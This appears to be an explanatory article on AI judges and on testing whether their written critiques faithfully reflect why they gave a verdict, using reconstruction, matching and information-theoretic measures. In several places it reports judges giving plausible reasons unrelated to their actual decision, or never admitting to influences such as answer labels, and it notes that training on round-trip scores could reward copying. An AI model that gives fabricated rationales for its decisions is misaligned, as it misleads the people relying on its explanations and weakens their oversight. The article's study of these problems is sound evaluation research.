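# Can the judged output be recovered from an AI evaluator's critique?

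## AI judges, their critiques and the case for a recovery test

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of text, usually one that another model wrote. The judge gives a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. It often adds a critique, which is a few sentences giving reasons for the verdict. People read the critique to find out why the judge reached that verdict. They may not be able to learn this from the critique, because a model can write a good reason for a decision it reached some other way.

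A recovery test is one proposed way to check whether a critique is based on the text it judges. A reader, either a person or another model, sees only the critique and tries to reconstruct the judged text. The idea is that a critique based on the text, unlike boilerplate, should contain enough detail to recover some of that text. No published study seems to have run the full test, which would involve regenerating judged outputs from critiques and comparing the results with critiques of known faithfulness. The case for the test therefore rests on argument and related experiments.

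### How a judge produces a verdict and a critique

For example, a prompt, $x$, asks how long a trip lasts if it starts at 14:10 and ends at 16:45. A model answers, "From 14:10 to 16:10 is 2 hours. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 25 minutes. The trip takes 2 h 25 min." This answer is the judged output, $y$, and it is wrong because the trip takes 2 h 35 min. The judge receives $x$ and $y$ and returns a verdict, $v$, which here is a fail, and a critique, $c$.

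Many judges also receive a rubric, an explicit, structured list of criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. With a holistic rubric, the judge makes one overall judgement. With an analytic rubric, it scores each dimension of quality, such as accuracy or clarity, separately. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, such as "states that the trip takes 2 h 35 min".

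Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement for open-ended tasks. The judge gets a separate call for each criterion. The prompt contains the conversation and one rubric item, and asks for two things back: an explanation, and a true-or-false value for whether the output meets the criterion. A program then combines the answers. If $v_k$ is 1 when the output meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion (negative for faults), the total is

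$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}.$$

An output that meets every desirable criterion and shows none of the faults scores 1. The formula does not include the critiques, so a critique can be empty or mistaken without changing the score, unless the judge wrote it before the verdict and it influenced that verdict.

The order therefore matters, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A critique written before the verdict can influence it, while one written afterwards can only report, truly or falsely, what led the model to that verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared the two orders, using two fairly small judges to train other models. Verdict-first judges produced the best-performing trained models in 12 of 16 settings, perhaps because a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict.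 They also correctly passed more criteria and correctly failed fewer, so writing the critique first does seem to change what some judges decide. Even a critique written first may not give the real reasons for the verdict, though, since a judge may be set to give a fail as soon as it has processed $y$ and then write reasons to fit.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, instead of one, and picks the better. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for judges that mark students' mathematics, assigns pairwise comparison to collecting preferences and single scoring to tasks that need an absolute mark, such as reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students. Chen and colleagues cite a legal benchmark on which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparison. Pairwise critiques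 are awkward for a recovery test, since a remark like "the second answer is more complete" describes a difference between two texts, and countless pairs differ in that way.

Both kinds of judge are now widely used. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists a judge panel that compares finished work in pairs, a three-judge panel that applies rubrics to legal documents, and a single judge that marks answers right or wrong. Chen and colleagues describe HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. In training, verdicts become rewards that push a model towards some answers and away from others.

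In grading, the critique reaches someone who will act on it, and a student who revises an essay in response to a false reason for the mark is worse off even if the mark was right. The assessment company No More Marking reports in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that it has applied a blend of human and AI judgement to nearly half a million pieces of pupils' writing, and that schools tend to prefer its automatic written feedback to its teacher-audio system. That is the company's own account, and results elsewhere are less favourable. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), three leading systems matched the human degree class on only about half of more than 750 undergraduate essays.

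### Three critiques of one wrong answer

Suppose the judge fails the trip answer, and consider three critiques that it might have attached.

- **Critique A:** "The last step is wrong. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes, but the answer counts 25."
- **Critique B:** "The answer is clear but inaccurate."
- **Critique C:** "The answer reads: 'From 14:10 to 16:10 is 2 hours. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 25 minutes. The trip takes 2 h 25 min.' This is too brief."

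A reader who has the task and critique A can reconstruct the faulty step and, by adding up, very probably the final answer of 2 h 25 min. A reader of critique B learns only that the answer was not 2 h 35 min. Critique C contains the full text of the judged output.

Critique C does little more than repeat the answer, yet it would win if recovery were the only criterion. That should concern anyone who proposes the test. An early set of instructions for people rating critiques, in *The Critique of Critique* (2024), reserved the lowest score for random text and for critiques that simply repeat the answer.

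### Accuracy, support and faithfulness

It helps to pull apart three questions that discussions of critiques often run together.

*Is the critique accurate about the output?* Comparing $c$ with $y$ answers this. Critique A passes because the output does count 25 minutes. Critique B also passes. The quotation in critique C is exact, and "too brief" is a matter of taste.

*Does the critique support the verdict?* Answering this means comparing $c$ with $v$ in light of the rubric. Critique A gives a solid reason for a fail. Critique B also gives a reason, though it does little more than restate the verdict. Critique C gives none if the rubric asks only for the right duration. This check is feasible, and Zhang and colleagues had a second model do it.

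*Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?* No comparison of texts settles this one, because it concerns what happened inside the judge.

The answers can vary independently. A judge might fail every answer under thirty words. If it writes critique A, the critique is accurate and supports the verdict, but the stated reason played no part in the decision. If it writes critique C, it gives its actual reason, and the fault lies in the judge. Another judge might misread "25 minutes" as "15 minutes", fail the answer for that reason and say so. Its critique misdescribes the output but correctly reports why the judge failed it.

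Existing measurements mostly concern accuracy and support. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked only at cases where a judge had picked the better of two answers, and used another model to check whether the rationale named the relevant error or merely restated the verdict. That is roughly the difference between critiques A and B. On a set of 245 hard items, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the error or a relevant criterion in 83.3% of the cases checked, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 44.4%. The 95% intervals are wide (50 to 100% and 11 to 78%), so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. The checking model also sometimes rejected rationales that a human accepted, so the figures are a little low. Even so, the results show that a judge can reach the correct verdict without giving an informative critique.

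*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went further and compared models' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, the task was to write advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the experts. The explanation from o3 included three of the experts' four reasons, among them that the rejected response broke the limit and never named the product. The explanation from o3-mini included none of the four and instead praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters". The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

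Wang and colleagues call this pattern of right choices with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which seems stronger than the measurement supports. Matching the experts shows that a model can list reasons that experts find good, but not that those reasons influenced its choice. The lists don't rule out that o3-mini chose based on the emoji and the heading, in which case its critique was unimpressive but accurate.

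The terms for this distinction come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An AI judge's critique is faithful when the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict, and it can be plausible without being faithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) applies the idea to AI judges in much the same way, describing a faithful explanation as one that reflects the features of the texts that determined the ranking.

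Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. The same goes for human "gold" answers, which reflect what the model should have done. By that standard, the comparison with experts' reasons measures plausibility. Critique A is easily the most plausible of the three trip critiques, but that is no evidence of what caused the fail. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a court that receives a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the court will take it for the model's real reasoning.

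They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the process it describes, so someone who looks hard enough can always find a mismatch. It is more useful to ask how faithful a critique is for a given judge and kind of task.

### The argument for the test

A recovery test is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the critique, only on whether a reader can recover the faulty step from it.

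1. A faithful critique names the features of the output that drove the verdict.
2. Whatever features a critique names, a reader can read off it without seeing the output.
3. So a reader of a faithful critique can rebuild the output in the respects that drove the verdict.

Suppose the judge failed the output because its last step was wrong. A faithful critique then names that step, and the reader learns that the output counted 25 minutes from 16:10 to 16:45. The conclusion does not cover the wording, the layout or the number of sentences, so failure to recover those does not count against the critique.

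By this argument, a critique is not faithful if a competent reader cannot use it to rebuild the features of the output that drove the verdict. But to know which failures count, the tester has to know which features those were, and a tester who knew that could check the critique against them directly. In practice, the tester would have to choose some features in advance, such as the final answer and the location of the error, and assume that they mattered.

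That assumption can fail. The judge may have compared the last line of the output with the reference answer and found a mismatch. In that case "inaccurate" fully states the judge's reason, so critique B is faithful and the diagnosis in critique A would be an afterthought. A reader of critique B can still recover the one thing about the output that mattered, that its answer was not 2 h 35 min, but a test that required the exact figure would wrongly fail critique B. The first premise also requires that something in the output drove the verdict, whereas judges can respond to a label attached to an answer and seldom mention it, as Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues found in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026).

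The second premise depends on the reader's skill, and rebuilding the real output also requires the judge to have read it correctly. A candid critique from the judge that misread 25 as 15 would lead a careful reader to rebuild the wrong output.

The three steps don't show that a critique is faithful whenever a reader can rebuild the output from it, though people who hear of the test are likely to infer this. Critique C is a simple counterexample, because copying a text doesn't reveal why it failed. Critique A is a harder case because it is specific, accurate and easy to recover the output from. The judge that fails all short answers could still have produced it by checking the arithmetic after deciding to fail the answer.

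Jacovi and Goldberg give a close parallel, an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used it would get better at telling when to trust the model, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decides. A reader's success therefore shows that an explanation contains information, but not that the information describes the model's reasons.

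The two inferences therefore need different evidence. To infer unfaithfulness from failed recovery, we need evidence that the missing features mattered to the verdict and that the reader would have recovered them from a critique that named them. To infer faithfulness from successful recovery, we need evidence that the recovered features affected the verdict, which requires changing the output and running the judge again. For example, an experimenter could change the 25 minutes to 35, correct the total to match and leave everything else alone. If the judge still fails the answer, the verdict did not depend on the faulty step, however well the reader did with critique A.

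## Three ways to recover the judged output, and what matching tests have found

Recovering a judged output can mean reconstructing the whole text, picking it out of a set of candidates, or answering set questions about it. A critique can contain enough information for one of these tasks but not another, so a recovery score means little unless we know which task the reader did. Researchers have tested picking from candidates on real AI feedback, and the scores were high. They have tested reconstruction mostly on computer code, where they can run the new program to check whether it behaves like the original.

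### The three procedures

In regeneration, the tester hides $y$, gives the reader the prompt $x$ and the critique $c$, and asks for the answer that the critique is about. A model's writing varies from one run to the next, so the tester collects several reconstructions, $\hat y$, and averages their similarity to the original:

$$R(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \text{reader}(x,c)}\big[\text{sim}(y,\hat y)\big].$$

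The function "sim" might count shared words, compare meanings or look for particular facts. A tester could also use the probability that the reader model assigns to the true text, or check whether the judge gives the rebuilt text the same verdict.

In matching, the tester mixes the true output with $n-1$ distractors, preferably other answers to the same prompt, and the reader ranks all $n$ by how well they fit the critique. Top-1 accuracy is the share of trials in which the true output comes first, and guessing gives $1/n$. Mean reciprocal rank also gives credit for near misses. A trial scores 1 if the true output comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

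A matching test can also run the other way, with the reader matching one output to one of $n$ critiques, and this can change the result. Suppose a judge writes "inaccurate" about a wrong answer, and the distractors are critiques that praise correct answers. A reader shown the wrong answer will easily pick out its critique, but a reader given "inaccurate" and five wrong answers can only guess which one the judge was describing.

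In feature recovery, the tester writes a list of questions before seeing any critique. For the answer about the trip from 14:10 to 16:45, the list might ask what final figure the output gave, which step went wrong and how many steps there were. The reader answers from $x$ and $c$, with "cannot tell" as an option, and the tester scores each question separately. Of the three procedures, this one matches the argument for recovery most closely, but it depends most on the tester's guess about which features drove the verdict.

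### How the scoring changes the ranking

The three critiques of the trip answer show how much the result depends on "sim". Critique A locates the error ("the answer counts 25"), critique B calls the answer "clear but inaccurate", and critique C quotes the whole answer and adds that it is too brief. Suppose a reader produces the reconstructions below. The word count is the length of the longest sequence of words that the reconstruction shares with the original in the same order, allowing gaps. A common measure called ROUGE-L is based on this count.

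| Critique | Reader's reconstruction | Words shared in order, of 21 | Wrong figures recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14:10 + 2 h = 16:10. 16:10 + 25 min = 16:45. Total 2 h 25 min. | 8 | Yes |
| B | From 14:10 to 16:10 is 2 hours. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 45 minutes. The trip takes 2 h 45 min. | 19 | No |
| C | An exact copy | 21 | Yes |

Wording overlap scores B far above A, because the reader of B happened to guess the layout and got only the two important numbers wrong. Meaning overlap may not help much. BERTScore, a popular version, compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them, so two sentences that differ only in "25" and "45" are likely to score as very similar. Feature accuracy on the wrong figures ranks A and C equally and B last.

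Critique C scores best or ties for best every time, so better scoring alone can't solve the problem of copying. If the tester removes the quotation, the reader can learn from C only that the answer was brief. C would then fail on a question about the final figure but could still beat A on a question about length.

### What round trips through a description have found

Code avoids some of these scoring problems. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024), a model described a piece of code in English, and the same model then rewrote the code from the description alone. The researchers ran unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should, and counted any rewrite that passed as a success, even if it looked different from the original.

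The best of their models, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, completed the round trip on 40.2% of a set of short Python problems, but solved 75.6% of them from the original human-written instructions. Some of the gap arose because those instructions included example inputs and outputs, which the describing model wasn't asked to supply. The models are from 2024 and the percentages are out of date, but the comparison still shows why testers should check how well the reader does with a good description before they blame a description for a failed reconstruction.

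Errors are harder to recover than correct code. In *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024) put faulty programs through the same kind of round trip to try to remove the faults. When GPT-4 translated the programs into English and back, 100 of 164 passed all their tests. The researchers checked these repairs by hand and judged 97 correct. They argue that models tend to write working code because they learn mostly from it. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses round trips for the opposite purpose, taking the altered programs they produce as deliberately changed versions for software testing.

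The same drift would affect a recovery test on judged outputs. If a critique omits a fault, a capable reader will tend to write the correct version. This is useful if the fault was the main reason for the verdict, because the rebuilt text will lack it, which shows that the critique left it out. But it also lowers the score of a critique that omits a trivial slip, and it may lead a reader to correct a fault that the critique did describe.

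The closest research to regenerating an answer from a written diagnosis is on multiple-choice mathematics questions. In *LookAlike*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) used 1,434 questions for pupils aged 10 to 13, each with three wrong options and a teacher's description of the error behind each option. They trained a model to produce each wrong option from the question and the description. Its output exactly matched the real option 51.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for *DiVERT* (2024), an earlier system that also generated wrong answers from error descriptions.

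One example from Parikh and colleagues asks for 130% of 40 and describes the error as "finds 13% of an amount rather than the percentage being asked". The description determines the answer, 5.2, yet a model trained on such pairs wrote 12. A recovery test would count this against the description, although the model reading it made the mistake. Current models would surely do better than the 7-billion-parameter one used here, but the case shows why a tester needs some critiques that are known to contain the answer, to check that the reader can follow them. The descriptions also differ from an AI judge's critiques because teachers wrote them to explain why a pupil might choose an option, and no verdict depended on them.

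Parikh and colleagues scored the generated options by exact match. For generated descriptions of errors, they used a model to check equivalence because they considered ROUGE-L and BERTScore unsuitable for open-ended mathematical content. Nobody appears to have tried to regenerate an essay or a research paper from its feedback, and the results would be even harder to score.

A failed round trip also doesn't show which half went wrong. Allamanis and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the describer's and the rewriter's abilities together. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that round trips don't always reliably show whether the outward translation was correct.

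One way around the problem is to compare descriptions without reconstructing the original. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a formal specification, a machine-readable statement of what a program must do, matches the plain-English requirement behind it. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation showed that the specification removed the last element.

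On 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, this method scored 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points higher than showing one model both texts, when accuracy on matching pairs and accuracy on mismatched pairs were averaged. About half of that lead remained when the single model received the same guidance on which differences to ignore. Letting the describer see the requirement lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.0 points, presumably because it then tended to describe what the specification should contain.

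An AI judge can't be blind in this way because it needs the task to judge the answer. Its critique will therefore mix facts about the output with facts about the task. In critique A, "35 minutes" comes from the task and only "25" comes from the output. A recovery test has to separate the two, and the first control below does this.

### Controls

The simplest control gives the reader the prompt and no critique. Allamanis and colleagues replaced the model's description with an uninformative note ("TODO: Implement.") and called the difference in success the forward lift. For a critique, the equivalent is

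$$L(c)=R(c)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \text{reader}(x,\varnothing)}\big[\text{sim}(y,\hat y)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the missing critique. The correction can be large. Google's Gemini Nano 2 completed 18.9% of the Python round trips, but its lift was only 3.7 points, so it would have managed about 15% with no description at all. DeepSeek-Coder's lift was 30.4 points out of 40.2. A negative lift would suggest that the description confused the reader.

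It makes sense to add a second baseline for critiques, in which the reader sees the prompt and the verdict. Without it, critique B would get credit for repeating the verdict.

Another control swaps in a critique of a different output. If recovery hardly falls, the reader was relying on the prompt or on remarks that fit almost anything. The swap is a much stricter test when both outputs answer the same prompt. A critique of an essay on tariffs won't help anyone rebuild an answer about a train journey, so a large drop in that case shows little more than that the original critique was on topic.

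Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect round-trip score by repeating the code instead of describing it, and that training a model on this score could produce this behaviour. They limited descriptions to 128 characters, partly to force compression. Someone testing critiques could also delete quotations, but this can remove essential content. The "25" in critique A, for example, is technically copied from the output, but it is also the point of the critique. It seems best to report recovery with and without quoted material, and to treat a sharp drop without it as a sign of possible copying, not proof.

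Having a second model paraphrase the critique without seeing the output tests whether recovery depends on meaning or on incidental wording. For example, feedback on a mathematics answer might repeat a student's unusual letter for a variable, which would identify the answer but have nothing to do with the mark. A paraphrase can remove that clue, but it won't remove content copied from the answer, since a paraphrase of critique C would still go through the whole answer.

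In a matching test, what a success means depends largely on the distractors. The most informative distractors differ from the true output in one feature that could have decided the verdict. For the trip answer, the tester could change 25 minutes to 15 or 45 and adjust the total to fit. A reader of critique A could still identify the original, but a reader of critique B would have to guess. If the tester didn't adjust the total, either reader could find the original just by checking which version adds up.

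Amster and colleagues noticed that when every mismatched pair contains a small edit, a model can score well by detecting edits instead of comparing meanings. So they also reworded correct specifications without changing their meaning. These made up 1,029 of the 1,854 correct pairs. A matching test could likewise reword the true output, so that a model can't identify it as the only unedited candidate.

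It is also hard to be sure that an edit changed only one thing. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) took useful reviewer comments on research papers and made each worse in a single respect, such as accuracy or tone. A model correctly identified that respect more than 94% of the time for every type of edit except making a comment generic, where it was right 62% of the time. The study edited feedback rather than outputs, but its results suggest that a loss of specificity may be harder to isolate than other faults.

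The last control is to use a reader from a different model family. Allamanis and colleagues deliberately used the same model to describe code and to write code from the description, because a model that writes code well might fail when given another model's confusing descriptions. Such a failure would have made their ranking of models unfair. When the aim is to test a critique, the greater danger is that the judge and reader may make the same guess about a likely error, or the same mistake in reading the answer. Information the reader would have supplied anyway will then seem to come from the critique.

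Using several readers helps with this and also shows how much the result depends on their ability. In a version of *claimcheck* that also showed the comparing model the specification, the blind description raised the weakest model's score by up to 27 points but did not improve the strongest model's score.

### Matching exam feedback to handwritten answers

The most direct evidence on critiques of real answers comes from a university entrance exam. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 1,752 handwritten mathematics scripts by applicants to civil engineering courses in Belgium. For each question, the model received an image of the answer and a rubric. It returned a justification for the examiner, a paragraph of feedback for the student and a true-or-false decision on each criterion.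 A program then added up the marks. In the paper's sample case, the feedback praises the student's factorisation and points out that the student forgot the negative square root when solving $\cos^2(2x)=1/3$.

Schaus and Ronval tested whether such feedback was specific to each student, using the first trigonometry question, which 442 applicants had attempted. They showed Gemini 3.8 Flash one answer at a time, with its own feedback and one to four paragraphs drawn at random from the feedback on the other 441 answers. Gemini ranked the paragraphs by how well they suited the answer. Each answer was tested once with each number of random paragraphs, for a total of 1,768 trials.

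| | Two candidates | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Own feedback ranked first | 95.9% | 89.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 94.1 to 97.7% | 86.7 to 92.3% |
| Accuracy by guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| Reciprocal rank by guessing | 0.750 | 0.457 |

With five candidates, Gemini made 46 errors, and in 38 of them it ranked the right paragraph second. Most of the errors involved almost identical, nearly complete solutions, which would probably get similar feedback anyway.

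These strong results rule out the possibility that the model gave everyone the same boilerplate. How much more they show depends on the distractors. Schaus and Ronval drew them at random, so many probably came from answers with quite different marks, and a paragraph that only reported which criteria a student had met would often have been enough to make the match.

A rough calculation shows how far that could go. Suppose each paragraph told the reader only which of $K$ equally common types of answer it belonged to, and the reader guessed whenever several candidates were of the right type. The expected accuracy with $n$ candidates would be

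$$\frac{K}{n}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right].$$

With 20 types, this gives 97.5% for two candidates and 90.5% for five, slightly above Gemini's scores. The sample question has five yes-or-no criteria, which allow 32 patterns of marks. Real patterns are not equally common, so the comparison is loose, but Gemini's scores are compatible with feedback that restates each student's pattern of marks in words and adds little else. Drawing distractors from students who met the same criteria would test whether the feedback contains more than that.

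The result also doesn't show that anyone could recover an answer from its feedback, because Gemini worked in the other direction, from the full answer to the feedback. A reader who saw only the remark about the negative root could probably reconstruct that step, but would have to guess at much of the working.

Another concern is that Gemini was both grader and matcher, so it could make the same misreading twice. Schaus and Ronval argue that a model's preference for its own writing can't have helped the matching, because Gemini wrote every candidate, but this doesn't rule out repeated misreadings. If Gemini misread a student's untidy 7 as a 1 and criticised the 1, it might well misread the 7 again during matching and count the mistaken feedback as a good fit. A model from another family, or a person, would be more likely to notice the error.

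Schaus and Ronval present the test as a measure of specificity, which they call necessary for useful feedback. They do not claim that it shows why the model awarded the marks. For future work, they suggest a "repair test" in which students or simulated students try to correct their solutions using only the feedback. This would measure whether the feedback helps, but it would not measure whether the feedback is faithful.

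### Shuffled reviews and counted quotations

Shuffling has a longer history in research on peer review. In a study first published in 2024 and retold by Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, GPT-4 wrote feedback on 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers used GPT-4 again to extract the separate criticisms from each review and to find those that AI and human reviewers had in common. If $A$ is the set of AI comments and $B$ the set of one human reviewer's comments, the hit rate is

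$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}.$$

For the Nature papers, the hit rate was 30.85%, about the same as the 28.58% between two human reviewers. The researchers then paired the AI feedback on each paper with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad field, and the rate fell to 0.43%. For ICLR, they shuffled the feedback among papers from the same year, and the rate fell from 39.23% to 3.91%.

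Feedback generic enough to suit any paper would have matched the reviews equally well after the shuffle, so GPT-4's feedback was clearly not that generic. But the test was easy to pass, because two papers in the same broad field can have almost nothing in common, and a comment that names the right topic will seldom match a review of the wrong paper. Telling apart 442 answers to one trigonometry question is much harder. The test also compared feedback only with other feedback, not with the paper itself. When 308 researchers tried the system on their own work, the main limitation they raised was a lack of specific, actionable advice, and one called its reasons "too vague and not domain specific".

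*Reviewer2* (2024) turns the same idea into a score that needs no list of comments. Take a generated review $c_i$ and the human reviews $r_{i,1}, r_{i,2},\dots$ of the same paper, and find the human review closest to it by BERTScore. Then do the same with the human reviews of other papers, and subtract:

$$\text{specificity}(c_i)=\max_k \text{sim}(c_i,r_{i,k})-\operatorname*{avg}_{j\neq i}\,\max_k \text{sim}(c_i,r_{j,k}).$$

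A generic review is about equally close to both groups, so it scores near zero. The subtraction removes what all reviews have in common, but the score, like BERTScore, still handles small, decisive differences poorly.

A more direct approach is to count how much of the output the feedback mentions. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, did this for feedback on school essays. They had GPT-4o extract the passages of each essay that the feedback quoted, then calculated $p$, the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay, and $q$, the share of essay sentences that the feedback refers to. Specificity is the F1 score of the two, an average that is high only when both are high:

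$$S=\frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

Chu and colleagues call $p$ "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the feedback refers to the text, so they are not using the word in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. They used these scores to train a smaller model to choose the more specific of two pieces of feedback.

In the trip example, one of critique C's two sentences quotes the answer, and the quotation covers all three of the answer's sentences, so $p=1/2$, $q=1$ and $S\approx0.67$. If we count critique A's second sentence as a quotation of the faulty step, then $p=1/2$, $q=1/3$ and $S=0.4$. Critique B scores 0. The copy therefore scores higher than the diagnosis, as it does in an uncontrolled recovery test. Chu and colleagues partly guard against this by scoring not only specificity but also whether the feedback fits the rubric's description of the score and whether it offers usable advice.

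Students' opinions of specific feedback seem to support treating these qualities separately. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, collected 2,988 short essays by Estonian students, each with feedback from a chatbot of the student's choice and the student's opinion of that feedback. A model rated 99% of the feedback as specific to the essay, but students found only 57% of it helpful. A revised prompt that asked for more concrete references to the essay mainly reduced complaints that the feedback was generic or repetitive. Complaints that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task reached 19% on the twelfth of the 13 assignments. Anyone trying to reconstruct those essays from the feedback would have reproduced the misreadings.

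## How much information a critique carries about the output and the verdict

A recovery score depends on how the tester compares the reconstruction with the original, and a poor method can rank a vague critique above a precise one. Information theory offers a score that doesn't need this comparison, because it measures how much a critique reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. It also shows how much of that reduction concerns the verdict, which is at most one bit for a pass or fail decision.

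### Entropy and mutual information

Let the capital letters $X$, $Y$, $V$ and $C$ stand for the prompt, output, verdict and critique as things that vary from case to case. The entropy of $Y$ measures how uncertain someone is about the output before seeing it:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Sixteen equally likely outputs have an entropy of 4 bits, since four such questions would identify any of them. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

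If sixteen outputs are equally likely and a critique rules out eight, the reader's uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 3, so the critique has supplied 1 bit. The mutual information between the output $Y$ and the critique $C$, $I(Y;C)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$, is the average size of this reduction, where $H(Y)$ is the entropy before reading the critique and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the average entropy that remains afterward.

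The reader in a recovery test also has the prompt, so the relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;C\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C).$$

A critique that says only that the answer concerns a trip from 14:10 to 16:45 would help someone who knew nothing about the task, but it adds nothing for a reader who has seen the prompt. Its score under the conditional version is therefore zero.

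### Estimating the gain with a language model

Nobody can list every possible answer with its probability, but a language model can assign a probability to any given text. It works through the text token by token, and the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole. A tester can do this once with the prompt and critique, once with the prompt alone, and subtract:

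$$g=\log p(y\mid x,c)-\log p(y\mid x).$$

This gain is the pointwise form of mutual information. If the probabilities are right, its average over many cases is $I(Y;C\mid X)$.

Suppose an answer has a log probability of −120 nats given the prompt alone, −90 with its own critique added, and −118 with a shuffled critique, which was written about a different answer to the same prompt. The answer's own critique adds 30 nats and the shuffled one adds 2. Those 2 nats probably come from remarks that fit most answers, which leaves about 28 that are specific to this one.

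A gain of 30 nats makes the true text about ten trillion times more probable. But if the text's log-probability after that gain is −90 nats, its probability is only about $10^{-39}$, so a reader would almost never reproduce it word for word. Measuring the gain can therefore reveal information that an exact-match test would miss.

The model's probabilities are only approximations, so the gain can be wrong in either direction. It is too low if the model predicts badly with the critique and too high if the model predicts badly without it. For example, a model might assign too high a probability to bullet points when every answer is in prose. A critique written in prose could correct that error and raise the gain without containing anything about the particular answer.

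Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested whether a model can estimate pointwise information by stating probabilities when prompted. The best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.78 with values calculated from human data. On two of the three datasets, the main difficulty was estimating the base rate, which is how common $y$ is before anyone sees the evidence. A tester who uses this method on critiques should therefore worry at least as much about the run without the critique as about the run with it.

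Woodrow and Piech also restate a result that links these gains to matching tests. Suppose the distractors are other answers drawn at random for the same prompt, and the reader's probabilities are right. The reader should then give candidate $i$ the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gain that the critique gives that candidate. If the true output has a gain of 3 nats and four distractors have gains of 0, the reader gives the true output a probability of 83%. A gain of 10 nats takes this above 99.9%, and 30 nats could hardly improve on it.

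Matching tests can measure only a small amount of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that contrastive estimates of this kind cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. With five candidates, the limit is 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits. The high matching scores that Schaus and Ronval found for exam feedback can't show that the feedback contained more than a few bits about each answer, although it may well have.

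### What the gain consists of

Assume for now that the judge is deterministic, so the same prompt and output always get the same verdict. The chain rule of information theory gives two ways to split what the critique says about the output and verdict together:

$$I(Y,V;C\mid X)=I(Y;C\mid X)+I(V;C\mid X,Y),$$

$$I(Y,V;C\mid X)=I(V;C\mid X)+I(Y;C\mid X,V).$$

Anyone who knows the prompt, the output and how the judge works already knows the verdict. The critique can't add anything about it, so $I(V;C\mid X,Y)=0$. Setting the two lines equal then gives

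$$I(Y;C\mid X)=\underbrace{I(V;C\mid X)}_{\text{verdict information}}+\underbrace{I(Y;C\mid X,V)}_{\text{extra information}}.$$

A recovery score reflects everything a critique reveals about the output, including information about the verdict. The information about the verdict can't exceed the verdict's entropy, which for a pass or fail is at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. If a judge's critiques had an average gain of 30 nats, at least 29.3 of those would be information about the output beyond the verdict.

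*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses an identity of the same form to study evaluators that sort a worker's reports into types. In one example, each report has one bit about the task and one random bit. A label that drops the random bit keeps all the information about the task. A critique can likewise leave out most of an output without losing anything that bears on the verdict.

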